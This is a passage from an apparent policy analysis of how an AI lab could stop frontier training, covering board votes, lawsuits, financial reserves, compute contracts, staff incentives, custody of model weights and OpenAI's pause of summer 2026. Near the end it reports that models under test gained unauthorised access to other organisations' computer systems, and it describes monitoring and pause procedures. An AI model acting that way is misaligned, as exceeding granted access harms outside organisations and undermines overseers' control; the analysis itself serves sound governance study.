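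A lab that had stopped would be especially vulnerable to such an offer. Suppose the lab was worth 100 while training and 20 after stopping, and a rival offers 70 because it plans to restart the work. Directors of an ordinary corporation can refuse a bid if they have a better long-term plan for shareholders, but a stopped lab may not have one. Directors of a public benefit corporation could argue that the sale would defeat the purpose of stopping.

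Shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its aims if they together hold at least 2% of its shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. At the offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. The people a dangerous model might harm have no such right. In principle, worried shareholders could together buy $2 million of stock and sue the board for not stopping the lab, but the court would judge the directors by the same lenient standard.

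Investors who disliked a stop would probably do better to attack how the board made the decision. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving a merger after a two-hour meeting with almost no documents. Most companies have since changed their charters so that directors don't have to pay damages for carelessness, but a judge can still suspend a decision made without proper information. OpenAI's directors acted in similar haste in 2023. A board that expects to stop a lab should have its evidence in writing before it votes.

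Investors could also claim that the company misled them when it sold its shares, and it might have to pay them damages even if the stop itself was lawful. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's listing document plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, a costly stop would be harder to defend, because shareholders could argue that nobody had told them to expect it. A lab can weaken that argument by telling investors, before they buy shares, the conditions under which it would stop.

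### A four-to-three vote at Anthropic

Suppose the four directors chosen by the Trust vote to halt training, and the three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, vote against it. A majority of the directors at a valid meeting is normally enough, so the halt passes.

An empty seat would change the result. In October 2026, loops noted that one of the Trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. With three directors on each side, Amodei would have decided the question himself, because the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The charter may have changed when the company listed its shares, but trustees who want the power to stop the lab should fill their seats promptly either way.

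If the chief executive objects, he still has to carry out the board's decision, and the four directors can dismiss him as chief executive if he refuses. They can't remove him from the board, because Delaware directors cannot remove one another, so he could keep arguing there for a restart. The four would also need a replacement whom the staff would follow. Lacking one was the main weakness of OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman.

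The founders might then try to use their 50.1% of the general vote. It would not let them remove the Trust's directors. They couldn't rewrite the charter by themselves either, because the board has to approve any amendment before shareholders vote on it. Changing the bylaws, the company's internal rules of procedure, might be easier. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld bylaws requiring unanimous board decisions, which a new majority shareholder had imposed on a company called Frantz. If nothing in Anthropic's charter prevents it, the founders could try a bylaw requiring five votes to halt training. The four would ask a court to strike it down, and they might succeed, because in 2004 a Delaware court rejected bylaws that the press magnate Conrad Black had used to obstruct independent directors.

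The founders' best option may be to bypass the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the listing document as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust together. Anthropic has created a separate class of shares for employees other than the founders, with votes only on certain limited matters. Which side the employees take could therefore decide the dispute legally as well as practically.

The trustees could also reverse the vote themselves. If they can replace directors by majority vote, three of the four trustees in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus could replace a director who voted to stop. If the board had voted four to three for the halt, the new director's vote could reverse the result.

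Meanwhile, investors sue and ask the court to suspend the halt. They would probably lose if the directors had studied the evidence and had no personal interest in the outcome. They would have a better chance if the four had voted because of one alarming test result they had not tried to understand. The big suppliers could join the suit as shareholders, even though most of their shares carry no general vote, and could make separate claims under their contracts.

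The Trust's four directors can order an indefinite pause alone, and the halt would probably stand, at least at first. But they could not dissolve Anthropic without a shareholder vote, which the founders can block by themselves. The founders could not dissolve it without a majority of the board, so the Trust's directors can also prevent a formal closure.

The same vote could be overturned at other companies. At OpenAI, the Foundation could replace the four directors the next day. At Alphabet, Page and Brin could use their shareholder votes to elect a board that would resume the work.

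### How a stop could be undone

Anthropic is well protected against a hostile takeover. It has five classes of common stock, and only one is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to Zinner, Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock after the listing, but in a class without general voting rights. Those shares generally gain votes if an unrelated buyer acquires them. But all the ordinary voting shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote, so nobody can outvote the founders by buying shares.

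This protection depends on what the founders want. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report reposted by Ya Libnan, notes that ordinary shareholders may have little practical influence. That helps founders stop a lab despite market pressure, but it equally helps them restart it over the objections of frightened shareholders.

Shareholders vote on an asset sale only if it covers all or substantially all of the company's assets. A board could therefore license the model weights to a rival, or transfer the lab's computing contracts, without a vote by arguing that it had kept most of the business. This gap is serious when a lab has decided to stop, because the weights may be all that a rival wants. An agreement to protect that decision should cover any transfer of frontier weights, however small a share of the company they represent.

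| How the stop could be undone | Possible safeguard | What could go wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders replace the directors | Staggered terms, with early removal only for misconduct | Directors who stop the lab by mistake are just as hard to remove |
| Founders or shareholders rewrite the rules | Changes need an outside body's consent | Bad rules last longer |
| A rival buys the company | A blocking vote held by founders or a trust | Whoever holds the vote may want to restart |
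| The lab sells or licenses its weights or chips | Outside consent for every such transfer | The lab cannot quickly move weights to a safer owner |
| Managers restart the work quietly | An outside observer with access to computing records | The observer leaks secrets or misreads ordinary work |
| A court suspends the stop | Written evidence and directors without conflicts | Preparing the case delays an urgent stop |
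| A government claims the weights or computers | Custody terms agreed with it beforehand | Officials learn exactly what to take, and may ignore the terms |

The last of these safeguards is the weakest. In 1952 President Truman seized most American steel mills to keep them running during a threatened strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who wanted to keep a stopped lab running would therefore need legal authority. But Congress can provide it, and existing statutes give the government considerable power over private industry for national defence. The government can also take property for public use if it pays fair compensation, and a private company's charter cannot override any of these powers.

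A lab could try to prevent a government seizure by destroying its weights. That would leave its researchers without the models they need for safety work, and managers who did it after receiving a lawful order could face prosecution. Settling the question of seizure with the government while relations are good would be safer, although it would give officials more time to prepare an objection.

### Someone inside or someone outside

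A stop authority inside the lab can act quickly because it sees test results as they arrive and can give orders directly to the people running the computers. But its members depend on the company for their positions, and often for much of their wealth. A bank's resolution authority, by contrast, can override the owners and does not share their losses, but it has to learn about trouble from a bank that may want to hide it.

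In an invented example, a lab's board and an outside body each order a stop 70% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not. Their mistakes are independent.

| Who must act | Real dangers that lead to a stop | False alarms that lead to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 91% | 19% |
| One of them, with no second body | 70% | 10% |
| Both together | 49% | 1% |

It makes sense to let either body order a short pause, since a false alarm then does fairly little harm, and to require both before an irreversible wind-down. A restart should also need both, so that either can keep the pause in place. However, the example overstates the benefit of this design. If the outside body sees only evidence that the lab has selected, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and having a second body will help much less.

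Giving many people the power to stop something does not ensure that any of them will use it. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own each important decision about a frontier model, because responsibility tends to disappear inside committees. They also want that person to be challenged beforehand by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through.

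They propose three stages for building up control. A lab would first publish who holds which powers, a step it can take alone. It would then sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop the lab. Legislation would come last. They examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and became binding law only later.

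The contract stage is legally possible in Delaware. In 2024, after a court struck down an agreement giving shareholders a veto over board decisions, the state changed its law to allow such agreements. A lab could issue one special share, often called a golden share, to an independent safety body and promise not to restart frontier training or transfer weights without that body's consent. Anthropic's Trust already holds a similar share, but it mainly gives the trustees the power to choose directors and does not let them order a halt themselves.

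A golden share can also keep a company going. In 2025 the US government obtained one in US Steel that gives the president a veto over some plant closures. A government with a share like that in an AI lab might use it to stop the lab from shutting down. A lab that issues a golden share to a safety body therefore has to specify which decisions it covers, who chooses the body's members, and whether the body can transfer the share. The lab also needs to pay for the body without being able to threaten that funding.

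### Public powers to order a stop

The United States has no general law setting out who may halt a dangerous AI system. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was an export-control measure, and the government has published neither the order nor its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier recognised the risks of frontier AI but expressly did not authorise mandatory approval of new models. State laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks.

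Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments for AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or what evidence or data to preserve. For example, the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar, but it rarely specifies who must press it and when. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power covers models on the European market, which is different from stopping a lab in California from training one.

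The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July 2026. Perez objects to the "kill switch" metaphor because it makes stopping an AI sound like a problem of building a reliable switch, when someone also has to decide who may use it, on what evidence, and who answers for a mistaken stop. He proposes requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where that is possible. Authorities would have emergency power to order a stop through infrastructure, such as the computers the agent runs on, and supervisors would have an enforceable right to see the evidence. Any such power could be abused, or used as hastily as the June order was.

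Another bill from the same month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license organisations to assess the largest developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had a procedure for prescribing corrective action. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give assessors an incentive to report problems, which a lab's own staff may lack.

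Under the bill, protection is acceptable only if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could therefore accept a substantial danger if the benefits looked large enough. A lab that promised to stop whenever it could not show that a model was safe would hold itself to a much stricter standard.

The bill would nevertheless help make such a promise enforceable. Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, hire an independent auditor each year, and publish its reasons within 30 days of changing the framework significantly. If a lab put its conditions for stopping into that framework, it would be legally required to follow them, even if its board had changed its mind about the danger. But the board could still amend the framework, and a lab that expected courts to enforce every word would have a reason to promise less.

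## Arranging the money, contracts and staff for a stop

Even if a lab's board has the votes to halt frontier training, the lab still has to pay staff, suppliers and lenders every month during the halt. If it runs out of money, it may lose control of the work it stopped. In an American bankruptcy, whoever runs the company has a duty to get as much as possible for its creditors. The lab's model weights would probably be its most saleable asset, and a rival might well offer the most for them.

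### What the labs owe

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But in the first half of the year, its operations brought in about $3.45 billion more than it spent on equipment (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

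Its computing commitments are far larger. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments falls outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The earlier estimate of up to $517 billion, in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, covered only agreements made up to August 2026.

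About $69.8 billion of this was due in the twelve months after September 2026, and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). The first year's bill is slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. But the company cannot count on that revenue. Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

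OpenAI's figures are older and less official. Its 2025 accounts, which a journalist made public, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of its costs went to Microsoft. The loss overstates the cash OpenAI used, because it includes pay in shares. Press figures repeated by Augment Pulse put revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at about $5.7 billion and the operating margin at around minus 122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. Sam Altman said publicly in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but he was describing its plans, not quoting audited accounts.

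Anthropic could afford a pause. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Together they would cover the first year's computing bill three times, even with no revenue.

A permanent stop would be much harder to pay for. If Anthropic earned nothing and paid its suppliers on schedule, the same money would last a little over two years, before counting staff or any other cost. It might run out sooner, since lenders could withdraw the credit line from a company that had just closed its main business. A lab losing money as fast as OpenAI did in early 2026 would be in a weaker position, because it has to keep raising money and its investors could end a pause by declining to invest.

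Closing Anthropic would not cost the full $895.4 billion, because a bankrupt company can generally abandon contracts it no longer wants, leaving its suppliers to claim damages alongside the other creditors. But those creditors would also want the weights sold, so a lab that relies on bankruptcy to escape its computing bills could undo the stop.

### A reserve for nine months

The simplest protection is a ring-fenced reserve, which the lab can spend only on a stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lab would need $2 billion a month: $0.3 billion for staff, $0.2 billion for winding down its services and $1.5 billion for computing. The reserve would need to hold $18 billion to cover nine months, which is the 180-day pause in the sample clause given earlier plus three months of winding down.

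The computing contracts make most of the difference to that figure.

| Terms of the computing contracts | Monthly cost during the stop | Reserve for nine months |
|---|---|---|
| The lab pays in full | $2.0 billion | $18 billion |
| A clause halves the computing bill | $1.25 billion | $11.25 billion |
| The lab resells its capacity for 60% of what it pays | $1.1 billion | $9.9 billion |
| The lab can leave after 90 days' notice | $2.0 billion for three months, then $0.5 billion | $9 billion |

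These figures are too small for Anthropic, whose commitments over the coming year average $5.8 billion a month. Nine months of those payments alone would total about $52 billion.

A reserve of fixed size would also soon be too small. According to Rijo, Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its two filings. The lab could instead promise that the reserve will always cover the next nine months of bills. Each new computing contract would then require the lab to add money to the reserve, making expansion a little more expensive.

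Shareholders and the managers who buy computing power would resist holding this reserve, because the money could otherwise pay for chips. If the reserve earns 4% a year in safe bonds and the lab could have earned 12% by investing it in the business, holding $18 billion costs $1.44 billion a year. The gap between the two returns may be much wider at a fast-growing lab.

An outside trustee should hold the money, because a board that changes its mind could otherwise spend it on training. The trustee would release it only when the stop authority orders a stop. The lab should also fund the reserve while it is financially healthy, since American courts can reverse some transfers that an insolvent company made in the two years before its bankruptcy.

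### Suspending or reselling computing capacity

A pause in frontier training would leave most of a lab's computing capacity idle. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Safety research would still need some of the research and development capacity, but probably not most of it.

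Anthropic's existing contracts give it some freedom to leave. The clearest case is an agreement with SpaceX that either side can end with 90 days' notice. AdValorem reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls under arrangements that one side can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met. By Tully's count, however, 70% of a group of deals worth $630 billion cannot be cancelled.

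Suppliers would strongly resist broader rights to suspend. Contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI made up more than half of the $2 trillion in orders awaiting delivery at the big cloud companies, according to a press report quoted in Idaho Business Review's *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report. The cloud companies are building data centres on the basis of these orders. If both labs could suspend payment at once, the suppliers' lenders would ask who would pay for the data centres.

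They would therefore charge for the right. Anthropic already pays significantly more for short-term computing than for capacity under its multi-year deals, so flexibility has a price. In the invented example, a clause that halves the computing bill shrinks the reserve by $6.75 billion, which saves $0.54 billion a year in holding costs, or 3% of the lab's $18 billion annual computing bill. If the lab also expects a 10% chance each year of having to stop, the clause saves another $0.675 billion a year on average, so it is worth paying up to 6.75% of the annual bill for it. If a supplier asked for 20%, the lab should put the money into the reserve instead.

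Reselling the capacity would be cheaper than leaving it idle, but the most likely buyer of thousands of frontier chips is another frontier lab. Another lab is also the most likely customer if the supplier takes the chips back and rents them out again. The lab that is stopping could insist that the chips go only to hospitals, universities or companies running existing models. Such buyers would probably pay less, and suppliers would want compensation for having fewer customers to choose from.

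Anthropic is also starting to buy chips for dedicated data centres that other companies operate. Owning the chips gives it more control over who uses them during a stop. But it will have paid for them in advance, so a clause suspending rent will not recover that money.

### Investors, lenders and insurers

A lab that tells investors in advance when it would stop should also tell them that their shares might then lose most of their value. Anthropic's amended prospectus includes part of such a warning. Rijo quotes its statement that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A reader who looked up the safety policy would learn that meeting this definition can oblige Anthropic to delay a model, but only under the conditions about rivals described earlier.

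A plainer warning might lower the share price. If investors concluded that there was a 10% chance of a stop that would destroy 80% of the company's value, they should pay about 8% less, which would be $6.5 billion on a sale the size of Anthropic's. Underwriters and existing shareholders would therefore object to the wording.

The discount would also give some evidence of whether investors believe the promise. If a lab announces strict conditions for stopping and its share price does not move, investors probably don't believe the lab would go through with it, though they may have already expected the stop or think it would protect the company from something worse.

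Lenders could accept similar terms. A bond could let the lab postpone payments for a year once an independent body confirms that the trigger has occurred, or it could convert into shares at that point, as a bank's debt can in a bail-in. Anthropic has already issued convertible notes, but investors buy those to share in the gains of a rising company, and a bond that converted when the lab stopped would give them shares just after the price had collapsed.

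Lenders would want extra interest in return. If they expect a 5% chance of conversion each year and a 60% loss if it happens, they need about 3 percentage points more, or $0.6 billion a year on $20 billion of debt. Postponing only the interest would cost them less but would do little for the lab. At 6% interest, a nine-month postponement on the same debt defers $0.9 billion, which is less than half of one month's costs in the reserve example. Postponement helps much more if the principal falls due during the stop.

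These bonds would also give a lab in financial trouble a reason to claim that its models were dangerous. The bond therefore has to define the trigger precisely, and someone other than the lab has to confirm that it has been met. An ambiguous definition can lead to a long legal dispute, as it did with Credit Suisse's bonds.

Insurance is the least promising source of money. Nolan reported that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning concerns damage to other people, but a voluntary stop would also be hard to insure, because insurers avoid losses that the customer can choose to cause and ordinary business-interruption policies usually require physical damage. No insurer appears to sell cover for a lab that halts its own work.

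Labs could pool money instead. Five labs that each paid in $4 billion would have enough for one $18 billion stop, but not for two. The pool would fail if a discovery about one lab's models forced the others to stop as well, which is likely because the labs use similar methods. Each lab would also have to agree to help pay for a competitor's pause, although labs that wanted the competitor to stop might consider this cheap.

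### Pay that rewards carrying on

Many of a lab's employees are also its shareholders. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, above their offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Staff could sell 10% of their holdings that day (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*).

An engineer with 100,000 shares, worth about $11.2 million at the opening price, would still have about $10 million in the company after selling a tenth of them. A stop that cut the share price by 80% would then cost this engineer about $8 million. Some people at Anthropic would surely support a stop despite a loss that large, but a shutdown plan should not depend on most of them doing so. Promising shares to charity does not fully remove the problem, since the donor still wants them to be worth a lot.

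One proposal from online discussions among people worried about AI is to explain to each new recruit, in person, that the company plans by default to pause AI development at some point, and that their equity might then lose much of its value. This would cost almost nothing. It would put off some applicants who care mostly about money, and those who joined could not say later that nobody had warned them. Managers would resist it because rivals recruit the same people without the warning.

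The conversation would still leave the engineer's $8 million at risk, however. To reduce that amount, the lab has to change how it pays staff, for example by paying more in cash or letting them sell shares earlier and spread their savings. Investors tend to dislike both because they want employees' fortunes tied to the company's, but that tie means employees could lose money if the lab stops.

### Keeping some people and losing others safely

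During a stop, the lab still needs security staff to guard the weights and safety researchers to find out whether work can restart. It can promise them retention pay, in cash from the reserve, if they stay until the stop ends. Paying 600 people $1.5 million each would cost $0.9 billion, a third of the staff budget in the reserve example. Colleagues left out of the scheme would resent it. The lab should sign the agreements early, because American bankruptcy law has tightly restricted retention bonuses for a bankrupt company's senior managers since 2005.

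The people who judge whether the trigger has occurred should not earn more for concluding that it has. That would replace pressure to dismiss an alarm with a reward for raising one. The lab could pay them the same amount whatever they conclude.

Frontier researchers are harder to plan for, because after a stop the lab no longer needs most of them for its main work but does not want a rival to hire them all. California, where many of them work, voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Labs also can't simply promise not to recruit from each other. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and several other companies end such agreements, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle engineers' claims.

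Paid leave is a legal alternative. Researchers who choose to stay on the payroll cannot work for a competitor, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in London on paid leave for up to a year. But a rival can outbid any salary the lab offers. The lab might do better to ask its own big investors and suppliers, who want its business, to promise in a computing or investment contract not to hire more than a few of its researchers for a year after a stop. Microsoft's 2023 offer to employ everyone at OpenAI shows why such a promise would be useful. Competition lawyers would have to check that the promise was no broader than the deal required, and employees would have good reason to object to losing their best alternative employers.

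### A conditional walk-out

Researchers could also organise a stop themselves. Under a 2026 proposal, individuals at the leading American and Chinese labs would pledge to stop capability work for a set number of months. The pledge would take effect only once enough of their peers at all the labs had signed it. They might take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab, without naming the labs. The author took the idea partly from biologists who gave up work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and was looking for someone else to run the project.

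The condition protects people from walking out alone, much as a lab can avoid stopping alone by making its promise depend on its rivals' promises. But people who pledge and then stay at work face no penalty, and because the names are private, colleagues could not even embarrass them. Workers on some American visas would have a strong reason to stay, because they would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

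A critic of the proposal argued that the less careful labs were perhaps two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long walk-out would need their staff too. The critic added that if progress depends mainly on computing power, losing researchers may not slow the labs much. The author accepted that researchers might not be able to have a large effect for much longer. Since labs now use AI for a growing share of their research, a pledge that takes years to fill may come too late.

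The tally could still help a lab's board. In 2023 OpenAI's directors were surprised by how strongly the staff opposed them. Directors who knew that 40% of their researchers had pledged to stop could judge much better whether staff would accept an order to halt. A lab could encourage honest answers by guaranteeing in employment contracts that anyone may move to safety work at the same pay once a trigger has occurred.

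### Whether anyone would fund such a lab

The obvious objection to all these terms is that investors would put their money elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that Anthropic's investors are betting on speed and will not let the labs slow down.

Investors have accepted unusual terms so far. They bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares despite the control its founders and Trust keep over the company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that the prospectus warned of existential risk and disclosed that training of a new model was more than a month late. Investors still pushed the price up by a third at the opening.

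This answers only part of the objection. Investors accepted terms that allow Anthropic to stop but mostly do not oblige it to, and they may see the founders' firm control as an advantage while the company is growing twelvefold in a year. No lab has yet tried to sell shares with a funded reserve, an outside trustee and a published list of findings that would halt its main business.

Judging by the invented figures above, such a lab could still raise money, but on worse terms. It would sell shares at an 8% discount and pay a few percentage points of extra interest, and companies accept worse than that. A lab can also reduce the discount by keeping more of its business going through a stop, for instance by selling existing models and developing narrow tools such as protein-structure predictors. If the stop destroyed 40% of its value instead of 80%, the discount would fall to 4%. The lab would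 then have to keep the narrow work from feeding back into frontier research.

The cost of these terms would be hardest to bear for a lab that is losing money and competing for capital with rivals that don't offer them. Anthropic was better placed than most to include them because investors were eager to buy and it had enough cash to wait for those who would accept the terms. It can still set up a reserve and renegotiate its contracts, but its new shareholders have already bought into a company that had done neither.

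## Rehearsing and carrying out the stop

A lab that has written its trigger, chosen its stop authority and set money aside still has to shut down in a sensible order, because taking some steps too early can make others harder. For example, announcing the closure before securing the weights warns thieves and departing staff while the weights are still easy to copy.

### The order of a stop

When an alarm goes off, the lab has to decide how much to check before it halts training. A quick check can catch a broken test or a misread result. A full assessment may take weeks, so it should come after the halt.

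OpenAI adopted a rule like this for signs that a model is misbehaving during training or testing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity, so the pause usually comes within about an hour of detection.

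Recognising the danger can take much longer than stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised activity by its models in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The ability to stop within an hour of an alarm does little good if the lab takes two months to recognise the alarm.

Halting a training run is fairly easy to reverse, because the lab can resume later from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Finding every run that the order covers, including small experiments and queued jobs, is harder.

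The lab also has to limit its own use of the model. Researchers may be writing code with it, and other models may be training on its answers. AI agents can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on to other work. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. The lab would then have a list of what to switch off. It also needs an older model for staff to use instead, or the halt will slow the safety work that has to follow.

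Meanwhile, security staff should count the copies of the weights, cut off access and move the copies to an isolated network. The lab should tell the board, government agencies and outside testers within hours, since they may know whether other labs have the same problem. Customers can wait a little longer if their service is unaffected. A publicly traded lab must also keep insiders from trading on the news, which is a good reason to announce it quickly.

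| Step | In a pause | In a wind-down | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the trigger | A quick check, then a full assessment after the halt | Outside teams confirm that the danger remains | Yes |
| Halt training | Save a checkpoint and stop within a day | Stop for good | Yes, while staff and chips remain |
| Limit internal use | Staff switch to an older model | Only safety researchers keep access | Yes |
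| Secure the weights | Cut off access and isolate the copies | Choose a permanent holder, or delete them | Only if the lab has kept them |
| Tell governments and customers | Within hours or days | Governments first, then customers with months of notice | No |
| Move dependent services | Usually unnecessary | Hospitals and other essential users first | Hardly, once customers have left |
| Keep a safety team | It studies the model in isolation | It leaves last, with the security staff | Hardly, once the team has scattered |
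| Decide what follows | Restart one piece of work at a time | Give up the chips, dismiss staff and dissolve the company | A restart yes, a closure no |

In a wind-down, the lab should leave the irreversible steps until last. It has to decide who will hold the weights before it gives up the data centres that store them, and it should keep paying the guards until the new holder has taken over. It should not dismiss its researchers until it has decided against a restart.

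When a lab shuts down, a hospital that relies on its model needs a tested replacement, and rival labs have the best ones. But the customers' money would then pay for the rivals' frontier training, a problem that banks do not have when they move customers. At the revenue rate Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, half of its customers' spending would be $34 billion a year. A closing lab could instead leave its existing models with a separate company that may run them but not train new ones. That would keep the money from rivals for a while, although customers would gradually leave as the models fell behind.

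### What to do with the weights

From May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic's written policy for model weights it could not protect was to try temporary measures first, such as storing them on an isolated network, and to delete them if none was good enough. It expected to need deletion rarely. The policy was meant for a company that would keep operating, whereas a lab that is closing has to find someone to guard the weights after it is gone.

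| Option | What it preserves | Main danger | Creditors' and buyers' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them under guard | Safety research and the chance to restart | Money for the guards runs out, or new managers restart | Strong, because the lab still owns them |
| Place them with a third party | Research under agreed rules | Someone hacks, pressures or persuades the holder | Weaker if the lab gave up ownership while solvent |
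| Transfer them to a government | Official research and lasting protection | The government uses the model for its own ends | Creditors may demand payment for the transfer |
| Delete them | Only what staff and written records retain | Someone has kept a copy | Creditors may sue over the lost value |

Creditors threaten every option except a completed deletion. If the lab goes bankrupt while it owns the weights, its creditors will want it to sell them, and a lender whose loan is secured on the weights can claim them ahead of the others. A buyer of the whole company would normally get the weights too. Even if the weights go to a careful buyer, American bankruptcy law lets many holders of technology licences keep using what they have licensed, so a lab has to check which partners already have rights to its models.

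If a lab deletes its weights just before bankruptcy, its directors could be sued for destroying the company's main asset. A lab being sued, for example over the books it used for training, must also preserve relevant evidence, which could include the weights.

Two American cases suggest what a court might do. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the trustee of a bankrupt waste-oil company could not abandon contaminated property in breach of laws that protected the public. Safety can therefore come before creditors, but only if a law already covers the danger, and American law does not yet treat model weights as hazardous. In 2001 the failed retailer Toysmart destroyed a customer list that it had promised never to share, after a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to compensate creditors. A government or a group of other labs could similarly pay to have weights destroyed, but the price might run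 into billions.

Placing the weights with a third party works better if no single organisation can unlock them. The lab can encrypt the weights and split the key among five holders so that any three can decrypt them together. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that three or more give in is about 0.1%. The chance of losing the weights is the same if each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing its part of the key. But the risks are not really independent, because five holders in one country could all receive the same court order. Some of them should therefore be abroad, if export rules allow it.

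A government can afford to guard the weights indefinitely, but it can also run the model for military or intelligence work, and the lab would have no practical way to get the weights back. A lab that fears misuse by governments as much as accidents should not hand over its weights merely because doing so looks responsible.

Deletion is final only if the lab finds every copy, and outsiders can't easily verify that it has. A lab that keeps its data, code and researchers could also train a similar model again. Deleting the weights would also cost researchers the chance to find out what had gone wrong. These are reasons to keep the weights for a while, since the lab can always delete them later. But the longer the lab keeps them, the more likely they are to be stolen. If thieves have a 1% chance of success each month, they have about a 21% chance of succeeding within two years. For a very dangerous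 model, the lab should set a deletion date when it locks the weights away, and require a new decision to extend it.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Both labs then tried out the early steps of a stop.

OpenAI's pause consisted of two overlapping pauses. In the first, which followed the July disclosure, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

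The second began when OpenAI, after a few days of tests, could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack capability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

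| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Stopped some of it for two weeks |
| Its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Held it until 28 August |
| Running models with risky tools in research clusters | Stopped, then restarted one workload at a time |
| Astra work below the new security standard | Paused it until it complied; much was still waiting on 18 August |
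| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued many under stricter controls, but was still holding some small runs on 1 September |
| Customer products and other research | Continued |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which gives the date of 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying customers were to follow within days.

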